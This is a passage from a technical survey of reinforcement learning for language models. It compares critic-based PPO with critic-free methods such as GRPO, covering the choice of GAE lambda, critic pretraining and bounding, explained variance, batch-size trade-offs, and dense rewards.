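| CodeForces | 11.7 | 12.8 | 11.4 | 8.4 |

This is a cleaner experiment than the one in Open-Reasoner-Zero, because the critic starts well trained, its targets keep the same form, and only the policy's λ varies. On AIME, λ = 0.95 and λ = 0.99 both score about 12 points higher than λ = 1, and the difference between their scores is too small to interpret. Each figure appears to come from a single run.

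The good result at 0.95 is surprising because responses in these runs could fill a context of about 8,000 tokens, and at 0.95 the outcome hardly affects the advantages of any but the last hundred or so. Earlier tokens were trained on changes in the critic's predictions, which Wang and colleagues later found to have the right direction only about half the time. Pretraining may have produced a better critic than theirs. Alternatively, a low λ may help by reducing the training signal on early tokens. *SPPO* shows a critic whose predictions separate correct from incorrect responses only near the end. With such a critic, early tokens get advantages close to zero at λ = 0.95, so training acts mainly on the last part of the response and avoids much of the noise. The experiments don't show which explanation is right.

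In a second ablation, VC-PPO scored 29.4% on AIME without separate values of λ, which Yuan and colleagues present as evidence for separating them. But the scores match the λ = 1 column above on both AIME measures and on GPQA, and differ only on CodeForces, so this version seems to use λ = 1 for both networks, not 0.95. If so, the ablation repeats the earlier comparison and doesn't test whether a λ below 1 harms the critic's targets.

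### A lambda that grows with the response

*VAPO* (Yue, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to testing this. VAPO, also from ByteDance, is a set of seven changes to PPO. It keeps critic pretraining and separate values of λ, and makes the policy's λ depend on the length of the response.

A fixed λ looks the same number of tokens ahead in every response, about 1/(1 − λ). VAPO sets this distance to a fixed fraction α of the response's length l:

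$$\frac{1}{1-\lambda} = \alpha l, \qquad \lambda = 1 - \frac{1}{\alpha l}$$

In a long response, the weight of the last residual in the first token's advantage is then $(1 - \frac{1}{\alpha l})^{l-1} \approx e^{-1/\alpha}$, as in the version Wei and colleagues use. For a response of 8,000 tokens and VAPO's setting of α = 0.05, the distance is 400 tokens and λ is 0.9975. The following table compares the outcome's weight under this setting, the old default, and α = 0.4, which Qi and colleagues use.

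| Setting | λ for 8,000 tokens | 400 tokens before the last | 1,000 tokens before | First token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed λ | 0.95 | 10⁻⁹ | 5 × 10⁻²³ | effectively 0 |
| α = 0.05 | 0.9975 | 0.37 | 0.08 | 2 × 10⁻⁹ |
| α = 0.4 | 0.9997 | 0.88 | 0.73 | 0.08 |

With α = 0.05, the final reward has a weight of only about two billionths in the first token's advantage estimate. In a long response, VAPO therefore passes the outcome signal back only to the last part, and the estimates for the opening tokens still depend on the critic. The formula gives the old default of 0.95 when a response has 400 tokens, and a lower λ when it has fewer. Below 20 tokens λ becomes negative, so an implementation needs a floor for it.

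With a perfect critic, a fixed λ may add unnecessary noise, but it adds no bias at any response length, because bootstrapping from exact values is unbiased. *VAPO* is therefore wrong to include bias in long responses among the problems that a fixed λ causes even with a perfect critic. The reason to raise λ for long responses is that critics make lasting errors.

The authors removed each change in turn and measured accuracy on AIME 2024, averaged over 32 attempts.

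| Version | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|
| Full VAPO | 60 |
| Without length-adaptive λ | 45 |
| Without separate λ for the critic | 33 |
| Without critic pretraining | 11 |
| Ordinary PPO | 5 |

Three runs of the full method peaked at 60 or 61, so these drops are far larger than the variation between its runs. The paper explains the drop to 33 by saying that the final reward fades as it passes back through the response, which suggests that the critic's targets in that version used a λ below 1. If so, this comparison is the test that VC-PPO lacked, and the result favours training the critic on the full return.

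The three drops of 15, 27 and 49 points add up to 91, but VAPO gains only 55 points over PPO. The changes depend on one another, so a drop doesn't measure how much a change would help on its own. For example, a bad starting critic can ruin a run even if everything else is right. VAPO also reports no run with the policy's λ set to 1. The 15-point drop therefore shows that the policy does better with a longer horizon than a fixed λ allows, presumably VC-PPO's 0.95, but not that a λ below 1 is better than using the full return.

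### One change at a time

Qi and colleagues designed a small test to find which parts of a recipe keep a critic-based run stable. They took 1,460 mathematics problems that DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B could already solve and trained that model on them for 1,500 iterations of 1,024 responses, or roughly 1,050 responses per problem. A sound method should bring the reward close to 100%, so a failure points to the optimisation rather than the difficulty of the problems. They checked for overfitting by measuring accuracy on AIME 2025. They report most of the results as curves.

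In Qi and colleagues' test, the reward of ordinary PPO with λ = 1 rose at first and then collapsed. Bootstrapping cannot have caused the collapse, because there is none at λ = 1. Training became stable when they replaced PPO's limit on the ratio of probabilities with a limit on the change in the probability itself, a variant called DPPO. Open-Reasoner-Zero had run ordinary PPO at λ = 1 without a collapse, but it took only one policy step per batch, while Qi and colleagues took four. At the first step the ratio is still 1, so the clipping has no effect.

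Lowering λ to 0.99 made DPPO unstable again. The runs that tested the next changes also used 0.99 as a stress test, because this setting lets the critic's errors into the policy's updates.

The first of these changes concerns the range of the predictions. A critic normally ends in a linear layer that can output any number, and in the test it predicted values outside the range from 0 to 1, which no average of rewards could have. Qi and colleagues passed the layer's output z through a bounded function:

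$$V = R_{\min} + (R_{\max} - R_{\min})\Big(\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{\pi}\arctan z\Big)$$

With rewards of 0 and 1, an output of 0 gives a value of 0.5, an output of 3 gives about 0.90, and an output of −3 gives about 0.10. The extreme predictions disappeared, and the reward approached 1 even at λ = 0.99.

The next experiment changed the critic's targets from those computed with λ = 0.99 to the final reward, while keeping the policy's λ at 0.99. Training became steadier and faster. This comparison isolates the effect of the critic's targets, and neither ByteDance study describes such a comparison as clearly.

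They then stopped normalising the advantages. Dividing by the standard deviation has little effect early in training but a large one near the end. Suppose 99% of responses are correct, all have the same length, and the critic predicts 0.99 everywhere. At λ = 1, the advantages are +0.01 for a success and −0.99 for a failure, with a standard deviation of about 0.1. Normalisation multiplies them by 10, so a failure gets a weight of almost −10. The multiplier keeps growing as the policy improves, even though there is less left to learn. Without normalisation, the reward rose about as high and AIME accuracy held up better. Open-Reasoner-Zero kept normalisation without trouble, but its training reward levelled off near 0.8, where the same calculation gives a multiplier of only 2.5.

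Finally, Qi and colleagues changed λ for the policy. A fixed 0.99 raised the training reward fastest, but AIME accuracy fell after an early peak. Setting λ to 1 avoided the decline but slowed learning. VAPO's formula with α = 0.4 gave faster learning than λ = 1 and a smaller drop in AIME accuracy than 0.99, and they judged it the best compromise. But with so few training problems, anything that speeds up learning also makes overfitting start sooner, so the ranking might differ on a large dataset.

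Most steps kept the earlier changes, so the order may have affected the results. For example, the bounded critic helped when its targets still came mostly from its own predictions, where one extreme prediction can make later targets extreme too.

### When high explained variance is misleading

Training logs usually include explained variance, the share of the variation in the critic's targets that its predictions account for:

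$$\text{EV} = 1 - \frac{\text{Var}(\hat G - V)}{\text{Var}(\hat G)}$$

An explained variance of 1 means the critic fits its target perfectly, and 0 means it does no better than a constant. According to NVIDIA's guide, values near 1 indicate accurate predictions of the return. In the small test, explained variance rose quickly to nearly 1 while training at λ = 0.99 was still unstable. Qi and colleagues trace this to the target $\hat G$, which contains the critic's own earlier predictions when the critic's λ is below 1. The critic can therefore match the target even if its predictions contain no information about the outcome.

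In an extreme case, the critic predicts 0.8 throughout a 10,000-token response that fails and 0.2 throughout another of the same length that succeeds. At λ = 0.99, the outcome noticeably affects only the last few hundred targets in each response, and the rest nearly equal the critic's own predictions. Explained variance is therefore 0.96 against these targets but −1.56 against the actual outcomes, far worse than a constant prediction would score.

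NVIDIA's default of λ = 0.95 for the targets makes explained variance still more self-referential. The interpretation in NVIDIA's guide is reliable only when the targets use λ = 1, as they did when Yuan and colleagues used explained variance to decide how long to pretrain the critic. A poor choice of target could also harm training in methods that act on the metric automatically, such as EVPO, which *S3AC* (2026) lists among recent work on critics. EVPO uses explained variance as a gate to improve its value estimates.

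Even with the right target, a good critic's explained variance won't always be near 1. The maximum is the variance of the true values divided by the variance of the outcomes. If every prefix in a batch had a 50% chance of success, an exact critic would predict 0.5 everywhere and score 0. The metric is most useful for comparing two critics on the same kind of prefixes and against the same observed outcomes.

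### Showing the critic the answer

The critic is used only during training, so it can use information that the policy will never have. Qi and colleagues gave their critic the reference answer to each problem. The problem determines the answer, so providing it doesn't change the true value of any prefix. It does make that value easier to predict, because the critic can compare the work so far with the answer instead of solving the problem itself.

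In the small test, reward and AIME accuracy rose faster and explained variance was higher, but AIME accuracy peaked earlier and then fell, which again looks like overfitting. On a dataset of about 40,300 problems, using the answer improved both training and AIME accuracy. Using official solutions also led to a modest improvement, even though only 7,300 of the problems had one.

*Le Critique* tested the idea more widely with Qwen3-4B-Instruct. On Reasoning Gym, a collection of automatically generated puzzles, the critic received the correct answer, in runs with one response per prompt and in runs with eight. On Sudoku, where the policy filled in one cell per turn, it received the completed grid. On CodeIO, which asks for the output of a program or for an input that would produce a given output, it received three other responses to the same prompt and their rewards. These responses are safe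 to use because the policy generated them independently.

The informed critic gave the highest training reward in all four experiments, each averaged over two or three runs. The gain was largest on Sudoku. To judge a partly filled grid, an ordinary critic must work out whether it can still be completed, which means solving much of the puzzle. All these runs used λ = 1, so the extra information could help only by reducing noise. Below 1, an informed critic could also reduce bias, since the policy's updates would also use its predictions for later tokens.

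But better predictions from the critic don't always improve the policy. Qi and colleagues also trained Qwen3-4B-Base on open-ended prompts, where another language model scored each response against a prompt-specific rubric. Showing the critic the rubric raised its explained variance but did not improve the policy. They suggest that the task may have been too simple for this to matter.

### The larger runs

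Qi and colleagues then compared their full recipe, Best Practice Critic Optimization (BPCO), with a strong critic-based baseline. Both used DPPO, full-return targets for the critic and a length-adaptive λ for the policy. BPCO differed only in its bounded predictions and unnormalised advantages, so the comparison isolates the combined effect of these two changes.

On the 40,300 problems, with the same 1.5-billion-parameter model, BPCO had higher training reward, AIME accuracy and explained variance against the observed outcomes. Each change was also removed separately from a run in which the critic saw the answers. Without the bound, the reward rose more slowly and AIME accuracy was lower. Restoring normalisation did only modest harm, probably because the policy was still far from solving every problem and the advantages had not yet become small.

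BPCO also reached substantially higher accuracy than the baseline on AIME 2025 with two versions of Qwen3-30B-A3B, a model with 30 billion parameters of which about 3 billion are active for each token. On the version that had already been post-trained, the baseline stopped improving after the first 100 steps. Separate values of λ and a length-adaptive λ were therefore not enough by themselves to make a critic reliable.

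### Where the results conflict

The studies changed different things, and held different things fixed.

| Study | What varied | Conditions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | λ of 0.95 or 1 | Critic without pretraining | 1 is better |
| Yuan and colleagues | Policy's λ from 0.9 to 1 | Pretrained critic, full-return targets | 0.95 and 0.99 are best, 1 is worst |
| *VAPO* | Fixed or length-adaptive λ | Pretrained critic, full-return targets | Length-adaptive is better |
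| Qi and colleagues, small test | Policy's λ of 0.99, 1 or length-adaptive | Bounded critic without pretraining, full-return targets | 0.99 learns fastest, length-adaptive is the best compromise |

The full return worked better for the critic in all the experiments that varied only its targets. Results for the policy conflict, most sharply between Hu and colleagues, who found a lambda of 0.95 worse than 1, and Yuan and colleagues, who found it 12 points better. Both trained Qwen2.5 models on problems with checkable answers and without a KL penalty. The most likely explanation is the critic's starting point, since a policy trained with a lambda of 0.95 depends on the critic from the first update. VAPO's fall from 60 to 11 without critic pretraining fits this explanation. Noise may also have affected Hu and colleagues' results less, because they averaged each policy update over 8,192 responses.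 Nobody has tested whether the critic's starting point explains the difference by swapping the two.

*Le Critique* argues for λ = 1 because it works without an accurate critic. Kazemnejad and colleagues, who tuned λ between 0.95 and 1 before measuring their critics, also settled on 1. Others prefer a lower λ, accepting some bias to reduce noise, because a noisy policy may not converge in the limited computing time available. The case for a lower λ is stronger when the critic is more accurate, which is why pretraining the critic, bounding its predictions and training it on full returns all appear in the recipes that use a lower λ.

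"Slightly less than 1" can also be a misleading description. In a response of 8,000 tokens, a λ of 0.99 gives the outcome practically no weight in the first token's advantage. A λ of about 0.99991 would give it half its full weight there. The sweep by Yuan and colleagues has no values between 0.99 and 1, so it misses almost every setting that would give both the critic and the outcome substantial weight in the advantages of early tokens. Qi and colleagues tested such a setting, since α = 0.4 gives the outcome a weight of 0.08 at the first token and 0.29 halfway through. But they compared it with λ = 1 only on the 1,460 problems. In their larger runs, every critic-based method used a length-adaptive λ.

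## Training runs with and without a critic

GRPO and other critic-free methods avoid a critic's errors and the compute and memory it needs, but they don't estimate a separate advantage for each token. Whether those separate advantages justify training a critic depends largely on how many responses the developers have the compute to sample.

### Why many developers dropped the critic

In 2024, *Back to Basics* argued that PPO was needlessly complicated for training on preferences. It compared PPO with simpler methods on summaries and chat responses, using Pythia 6.9B and Llama 7B. The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred the trained model's response to a reference response.

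| Method | Critic | Summaries, Pythia | Chat, Pythia | Chat, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Yes | 67.6% | 29.2% | 32.0% |
| Policy gradient with λ = 1 and no clipping | Yes | 70.4% | 36.4% | 52.3% |
| REINFORCE | No | 70.7% | 37.9% | 55.3% |
| Leave-one-out, four responses per prompt | No | 77.9% | 43.7% | 64.1% |

In this comparison, REINFORCE, an early policy gradient method, treated the whole response as one action and used the average of past rewards as its baseline. It did at least as well as the methods with a critic. In separate PPO runs with λ at 0, 0.5, 0.95 and 1, the reward rose with λ. The proposed explanation is that a pretrained model puts nearly all its probability on a few tokens at each step, which keeps the gradient noise low, so reducing the noise further with a lower λ isn't worth the bias it adds.

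However, the responses were short. In the Llama chat runs, the average length ranged from 17 tokens for PPO to 61 for leave-one-out, so the results are weak evidence about reasoning that is thousands of tokens long. PPO's very short answers may also explain part of its low score.

DeepSeek introduced GRPO the same year with its DeepSeekMath model. Parthasarathi, Reymond and colleagues (2025), in *GRPO-λ*, summarise the reasons for removing the critic. The critic has to be accurate at every token, even though the only signal is a pass or fail at the end of the response. It also starts behind the already competent policy when developers initialise it from a reward model. According to Wei and colleagues, most open-source developers abandoned critics after the success of DeepSeek-R1, which DeepSeek also trained with GRPO.

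### Alignment and noise scale

Recent critic-based methods have again outperformed GRPO, but usually in comparisons at a single batch size. Wei and colleagues argue that which method performs better can depend on the batch size, meaning the number of responses per policy update. They describe a method's gradient estimate with two numbers.

- **Alignment**, c, is the cosine of the angle between the method's average gradient and the true policy gradient. It is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular.
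- **Noise scale**, ν, is the variance of the gradient from one response, divided by the squared length of the average gradient. With a batch of ν responses, the noise is typically as large as the average gradient itself.

For a batch of B responses, the expected cosine between the estimated and true gradients is approximately

$$\frac{c}{\sqrt{1+\nu/B}}$$

The formula comes from dividing the length of the batch gradient's component along the true gradient by the length of the whole batch gradient. Noise adds nothing to that component on average, so its average length is c times the length of the average gradient. But noise typically makes the whole batch gradient $\sqrt{1+\nu/B}$ times as long as the average gradient.

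A larger batch reduces the noise term but cannot raise the cosine above c. GRPO without division by the standard deviation has c = 1. PPO with a λ below 1 usually has a lower c, because the critic's errors bias the gradient, but it may also have a lower noise scale. If so, and if PPO has the higher cosine in small batches, GRPO overtakes it at a batch size of

$$B^* = \frac{c^2\,\nu_G - \nu_P}{1 - c^2}$$

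Here c is PPO's alignment, and $\nu_G$ and $\nu_P$ are the noise scales of GRPO and PPO.

Suppose GRPO has a noise scale of 4,000. One version of PPO relies heavily on its critic, with c = 0.8 and ν = 1,000. Another relies on it lightly, with c = 0.95 and ν = 2,000. The expected cosines are then:

| Responses per batch | GRPO | PPO, heavy reliance | PPO, light reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 0.25 | 0.36 | 0.32 |
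| 4,096 | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.78 |
| 65,536 | 0.97 | 0.79 | 0.94 |

GRPO overtakes the version that relies heavily on the critic at (0.64 × 4,000 − 1,000)/(1 − 0.64) ≈ 4,300 responses, and the version that relies on it lightly at about 16,500. With 256 responses, even a clearly biased critic gives a better direction than GRPO.

Longer responses can move the crossover to larger batches. Wei and colleagues prove that when the final reward lies between 0 and 1, the variance of a simple gradient estimate without a critic grows at most in proportion to the number of actions. If the true gradient does not shrink as responses get longer, the noise scale also grows at most in proportion. This is an upper bound, so a response ten times as long may not need a batch ten times as large.

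### More than 1,200 runs

To test the analysis, Wei and colleagues trained policies more than 1,200 times, including 96 runs with language models. PPO and GRPO used the same policy objective, which limits updates by ignoring any token whose probability ratio is below 0.5 or above 5. The two methods differed in how they calculated advantages and grouped responses.

PPO used a length-adaptive λ, with α set to 0.1, 0.5 or 1.5. A smaller α makes PPO rely more on the critic. The critic always trained on the full return.

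For the mathematics experiments, the policy was Qwen2.5-3B Base, with responses of up to 4,096 tokens. The table gives average accuracy over five tests and three training runs.

| Responses per batch | GRPO | PPO, α = 0.1 | PPO, α = 0.5 | PPO, α = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 40.3% | 42.4% | 43.0% | 41.5% |
| 16 | 43.3% | 44.7% | 45.2% | 44.3% |
| 64 | 44.9% | 45.9% | 45.7% | 45.8% |
| 256 | 46.5% | 46.0% | 47.3% | 47.2% |
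| 1,024 | 48.3% | 46.3% | 48.1% | 47.9% |
| 4,096 | 48.1% | 46.9% | 48.2% | 48.1% |

The results follow the pattern the formula predicts. The best PPO setting beats GRPO by 2.7 points with 4 responses and by 1.9 with 16. With 1,024 or more responses, GRPO matches the two PPO settings that rely less on the critic and beats the one that relies on it most.

The terminal agents were versions of Qwen3.5-4B that ran commands in a sandbox for up to 64 turns, with a context of 65,536 tokens. Hidden tests on the final state of the sandbox determined the reward. These are the average scores on two benchmarks:

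| Responses per batch | GRPO | PPO, α = 0.5 | PPO, α = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 29.1% | 33.8% | 32.0% |
| 512 | 32.9% | 37.5% | 38.8% |
| 2,048 | 38.9% | 39.1% | 38.5% |

PPO led by up to 5.9 points at the smaller batch sizes, and all three methods tied at 2,048 responses per batch. With α = 1.5, PPO needed 512 responses per batch to reach the score that GRPO reached with 2,048. But each figure comes from one training run, and the reported standard errors cover only repeated tests of the finished model, not variation between training runs. PPO led in all four comparisons at the smaller batch sizes, which makes chance a less likely explanation, although each GRPO run was used in two of them.

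Some of PPO's lead may come from having more tasks in each batch. A batch of 128 attempts covered 128 tasks for PPO, but only 8 for GRPO, with 16 attempts at each. GRPO also gets no training signal from a task if all 16 attempts get the same reward. A critic makes it possible to train on one attempt per task, so the greater variety of tasks is a benefit of the critic, but it is separate from the benefit of token-level advantages.

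Experiments with two simulated control tasks, Pendulum and HalfCheetah, suggest that the critic is more useful as a baseline than for evaluating individual actions. Each episode had 5, 25 or 200 actions and a single reward at the end. On a scale from 0 to 1, PPO with λ = 1, which uses the critic only as a baseline, scored within 0.004 of PPO with α = 1.5 at every batch size. None of the language-model experiments used λ = 1, so they can't show whether the same is true for text.

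Episode length also mattered in the control tasks. In Pendulum with α = 0.1, GRPO took the lead at a batch size of 4 for episodes of 5 actions, 256 for 25 actions and 65,536 for 200 actions. In HalfCheetah, which has more joints to control, PPO with α = 0.5 or 1.5 was still ahead at a batch size of 65,536 for the longest episodes.

### What the critic costs

In the terminal experiments, PPO with α = 0.5 scored 33.8% with 128 responses per batch and used an estimated 91 GPU-hours. GRPO scored 32.9% with 512 responses and used 342. Wei and colleagues exclude the critic's pretraining, which took about 50 GPU-hours, from these figures because all the PPO runs shared it. A developer who also had to pretrain the critic would need about 141 GPU-hours, less than half of GRPO's total.

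Critic pretraining matters more for the smallest mathematics runs. The critic learned from 3,200 responses before training began, and the PPO run with batches of 4 used another 3,200. PPO used 6,400 responses in total to reach 43.0%, while GRPO with batches of 16 needed 12,800 to reach 43.3%. The critic still reduced the number of responses needed, but by a factor of about two rather than the four suggested by the batch sizes.

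At large batch sizes, the critic is no longer worth the compute it uses. With 2,048 responses per batch, GRPO matched PPO in the terminal tasks with 18% to 29% less compute. As a rough guide, a critic in this setting is worth using if it lets developers sample about 30% fewer responses.

The balance also depends on how much GPU time it takes to generate responses. Generation took about 80% of GRPO's GPU time in the terminal runs. *PEARL* (2026) reports a similar share for Qwen3-8B on the software repair benchmark SWE-bench, where generation and interaction with the environment took 81.8% of the running time, even with four times as many GPUs as training had. When generation takes most of the time, the critic accounts for a smaller share of the total, and each response it makes unnecessary saves more time.

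Wei and colleagues used one starting model per language task and did not vary the size of the critic. They also used the same policy learning rate at every batch size. Other researchers have found that adjusting the learning rate can make small batches more efficient, so tuning it might change the gap at small batch sizes.

In all the main PPO runs, the critic also received the reference solution for mathematics tasks, or the grading tests and target state for terminal tasks. Removing the solution changed average accuracy in mathematics by at most 0.3 points, but that test used only α = 1.5. Removing it might do more harm at α = 0.1, where training relies more on the critic.

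### Measuring the gradients

Checking the formula for the expected cosine directly requires the true gradient, which Wei and colleagues estimated in the control tasks from about two million episodes per checkpoint. They measured c and ν in batches of 65,536 and used them to predict the cosine at six smaller batch sizes. The median error was 0.003 in HalfCheetah and 0.015 in Pendulum.

In HalfCheetah, PPO's alignment was lower than GRPO's at every checkpoint from update 500 onwards. The setting that relied most on the critic lost more alignment as training continued. PPO had the lower noise scale in 66 of 90 comparisons. In the other 24, GRPO is better at every batch size according to the formula. As episodes grew from 5 to 200 actions, GRPO's noise scale rose from 144 to 4,032 in HalfCheetah and from 13 to 533 in Pendulum.

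No such measurements of alignment and noise scale exist for the language-model runs. Wei and colleagues estimated gradient directions in mathematics, but only to check how many responses per prompt each method should use. The accuracy results fit the explanation but don't show how much the critic biased the language model's gradient.

### One response per prompt

GRPO cannot calculate an advantage until every response in a group has finished. Agent tasks can vary greatly in length, so finished responses can't be used until the slowest one is done, and the policy keeps changing in the meantime. Hou, Li and colleagues (2026) avoid this delay in *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*. Their method, SAO, samples one response per prompt, uses a critic, and trains on each response as soon as it is complete.

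SAO ignores tokens whose probability has changed too much since the policy generated them. It updates the critic twice for every policy update and freezes the critic's attention layers, where training was least stable. The policy's λ adapts to response length, with α = 1.5, and the critic trains on the full return.

With Qwen3-30B-A3B and batches of 128, ordinary GRPO collapsed after about 160 steps. A fairer comparison is with a version of GRPO that uses SAO's rule for ignoring tokens, which scored 27.0% on SWE-bench Verified. SAO scored 29.8%, and the model scored 23.0% before training. In mathematics with a Python tool, SAO was about 4 points ahead on each of four tests. The table gives two of these results, along with results for versions of SAO with one part removed.

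| Version | AIME 2025 | BeyondAIME |
|---|---|---|
| SAO | 97.3% | 74.8% |
| One critic update per policy update | 95.0% | 69.8% |
| Attention layers not frozen | 90.6% | 74.5% |
| Average of each prompt's last eight rewards in place of a critic | 79.8% | 55.3% |
| GRPO with the same rule for ignoring tokens | 93.5% | 70.8% |

SAO's lead depends on how the critic is trained. With one critic update instead of two, SAO falls below GRPO on BeyondAIME, and without frozen attention it falls below GRPO on AIME 2025. The gap on AIME 2025 is also only about one problem out of 30. Still, the experiments by Wei and colleagues would suggest a lead at this batch size on long tasks. Z.AI has since used SAO to train GLM-5.2, a model with 750 billion parameters.

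A critic also makes it possible to learn from situations that occur only once. GRPO cannot train on a single response because it has nothing to compare the response with. In a simulated writing task, Hou and colleagues changed which style earned a reward partway through training. SAO recovered faster than a method whose baseline was the average of the last 128 rewards, because that average still reflected the old preference.

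### Tool output between the policy's tokens

An agent's transcript alternates between text the policy wrote and text from the environment, such as the output of a command. SAO skips the environment's text when it calculates GAE. The residual at the last token of an action uses the critic's prediction at the start of the next action:

$$\delta = r + \gamma V(\text{start of next action}) - V(\text{last token of this action})$$

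Without this change, 2,000 tokens of command output would shrink the weight of later residuals as much as 2,000 tokens of the policy's own writing. Hou and colleagues add that skipping the output filters out randomness from the environment, but this is only partly true, because the critic's prediction at the start of the next action already takes the output into account. If a command happens to return something helpful, the prediction rises and the action before it gets the credit.

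Hou and colleagues also tested whether separate values for each token are useful. In two versions, every token in a turn received the same advantage. After 400 steps, the token-level version scored 89.8% on AIME 2025 and 66.8% on BeyondAIME. The better of the two turn-level versions scored 87.3% and 62.8%.

### Combining turns and tokens

In *VETTA* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026), turn-level advantage estimates did better than token-level ones in most tasks. On Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle with a sparse reward, GRPO solved 28.7% of the puzzles, PPO with token-level advantages solved 35.4%, and PPO with turn-level advantages solved 78.1%. The paper's method, also called VETTA, combines the two levels and solved 84.9%.

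Its critic has one output for the value at the start of each turn and another for the value at each token. The advantage of token j in turn k is

$$A_{k,j} = A_k^{\text{turn}} + \kappa\big(A_{k,j}^{\text{token}} - \bar A_k^{\text{token}}\big)$$

where $\bar A_k^{\text{token}}$ is the average token-level advantage in that turn and κ sets the strength of the token-level part. Subtracting the average means that this part only moves credit between tokens and leaves the turn's average unchanged.

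VETTA sets γ and λ to 1 for the token-level estimates, so each token's advantage is the return minus the critic's prediction. The return is the same for every token in the turn, so subtracting the turn's average advantage cancels it, leaving the critic's average prediction for the turn minus its prediction at that token. With predictions of 0.5, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.4, the four tokens get −0.05, −0.15, +0.15 and +0.05, whether the agent succeeds or fails. The token before the drop from 0.6 to 0.3 gets the least credit, as it should if the critic is right. But if the critic is wrong, the outcome can't correct its errors within a turn, as it normally would with λ = 1.

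Chen and colleagues separated the parts on WebShop, a simulated shopping site, with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct.

| Advantage for the policy | Critic learns values for | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Token | Tokens | 44.8% |
| Turn | Turns | 68.0% |
| Token | Both | 67.4% |
| Turn | Both | 59.8% |
| Turn plus token, average not subtracted | Both | 55.0% |
| Turn plus token, average subtracted | Both | 72.8% |

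The combination scores 4.8 points above the best single-level version. However, training the critic on both kinds of value raised the token-only result by 23 points and lowered the turn-only result by 8. Differences between training runs may explain this uneven pattern, and could also explain the 4.8-point lead. The error bars in the main comparisons come from repeatedly sampling one trained model, so they don't measure variation between training runs.

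With larger models, the token-level part seems to add little in most tasks. VETTA solved 95.5% of household tasks in ALFWorld, compared with 94.3% for turn-level PPO, and 52.2% of science tasks in ScienceWorld, compared with 50.7%. The token-level part may not account for all of this difference, because VETTA also used a smaller critic and a κ that varied from 0.25 to 3 between benchmarks.

The smaller critic kept only the first 2 of the model's 28 layers. On both ALFWorld and WebShop, this cut the critic's share of training-step time from more than a quarter to about 4%, and average success was higher than with the full critic. If this carries over to harder tasks, the extra compute a critic needs will be a much weaker objection to using one.

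The length of a turn may explain why the two studies disagree about token-level advantages. A turn in SAO's mathematics runs can contain a long piece of reasoning with several decisions in it, so one advantage for the whole turn loses information. In Sokoban or ALFWorld, the model mainly chooses the next move in each turn. Neither study varied turn length to test this explanation.

### Traces without a critic

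*GRPO-λ* tries to bring λ into GRPO without adding a critic. It starts from a rearrangement of the GAE gradient. Instead of collecting all the later residuals for each token, one can collect all the earlier tokens for each residual:

$$\sum_t \hat A_t\, \nabla \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t) = \sum_t \delta_t \sum_{l=0}^{t} (\gamma\lambda)^l\, \nabla \log \pi(a_{t-l} \mid s_{t-l})$$

The inner sum, called an eligibility trace, records which recent tokens should share the credit when the critic's prediction changes. The rearrangement is exact, but without a critic there are no residuals to use. Parthasarathi and colleagues instead use the response's GRPO advantage as $\delta_t$ at every position.

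Since that advantage is the same throughout the response, the traces can't identify which tokens mattered. They only weight tokens by position. Before any clipping and with γ = 1, a token with N tokens left, counting itself, has its usual GRPO gradient multiplied by

$$1 + \lambda + \dots + \lambda^{N-1} = \frac{1-\lambda^N}{1-\lambda}$$

At λ = 0, the multiplier is 1 for every token, which gives ordinary GRPO. At λ = 0.99, the first token of a 256-token response gets about 92 times the weight of the last. This reinforces an early mistake in a successful response far more strongly than GRPO does.

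The method still improved average accuracy across five mathematics tests for all four models. The gains ranged from 1.2 points on a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model to 5.8 points on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, and a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose from 42.9% to 45.1%. Responses were limited to 256 tokens, or 768 for the largest model.

The traces may not have caused all of this. To keep training stable, Parthasarathi and colleagues also raised every advantage below −0.1 to −0.1, so failed responses had much less influence than successful ones. They list this limit as a setting specific to their method, so the comparison with GRPO changed both the traces and the limit.

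## Training runs with denser rewards

GRPO-λ weights tokens only by position, because its signal is the same for the whole response. Other researchers have tried to reward individual steps, phrases or tokens before the response ends. These rewards can add information that the final score lacks, for example by penalising an invalid step in a solution with the right answer. They can also provide the same information as the final score, but closer to the tokens responsible for it.

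In their argument for whole-response scores, He and colleagues separate the effect of extra information from the effect of where rewards are placed. If every intermediate reward depends only on the text written so far, giving the total reward at the end leaves the expected gradient unchanged at λ = 1. They suspect that the gains from dense rewards come mainly from extra information, and say that experiments would have to measure how much placement contributes.

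When λ is below 1, the timing of a reward affects how much it contributes to a token's advantage. Suppose a step checker subtracts 0.5 for an error made 1,000 tokens before the end. If PPO applies the penalty immediately, the penalty counts in full towards the faulty token's advantage at any λ. If PPO applies it at the end and λ is 0.95, it adds almost nothing to that advantage, so PPO discourages the token only once the critic has learned to predict the penalty.

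### Labels from people

*Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (2023) was an early test of dense rewards for language models. Annotators marked irrelevant or incorrect passages, a reward model learned from the marks, and PPO trained the language model using the reward model's scores for short pieces of text. Nikulkov cites the work as evidence that dense feedback can make training on preferences much more effective. But marked passages contain more information than a preference between two responses, so a gain over ordinary PPO may come from that extra information rather than from the position of the rewards.

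*Let's Verify Step by Step* collected about 800,000 human judgements of individual steps in some 75,000 solutions to mathematics problems. This averages about eleven labels per solution, whereas a program can check a final answer with almost no human effort. The process reward model trained on these labels was used to choose among finished solutions, not to train the policy that wrote them. Its success therefore shows that step labels can train a model to evaluate solutions well, but it is weaker evidence that they produce a good training reward.

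Outside mathematics, step labels are expensive and also harder to define. Yin, Yang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Segmenting Text and Learning Their Rewards for Improved RLHF in Language Model* that a sentence in a summary or a conversation has no clear standard of correctness, while people can compare whole responses more easily.

Some researchers have replaced the annotators with a stronger language model. In *TLCR* (2024), a model rewrites the response, and each token's label depends on whether the rewrite keeps, removes or replaces it. In *Beyond Sparse Rewards* (2024), a critic model picks out good and bad passages, which receive positive and negative rewards respectively. The quality of these labels depends on the stronger model, and Nikulkov notes that such models are often expensive and proprietary.

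### Labels from sampled continuations

*Math-Shepherd* (2023) produces step labels without human annotators or a stronger model. The procedure has four stages.

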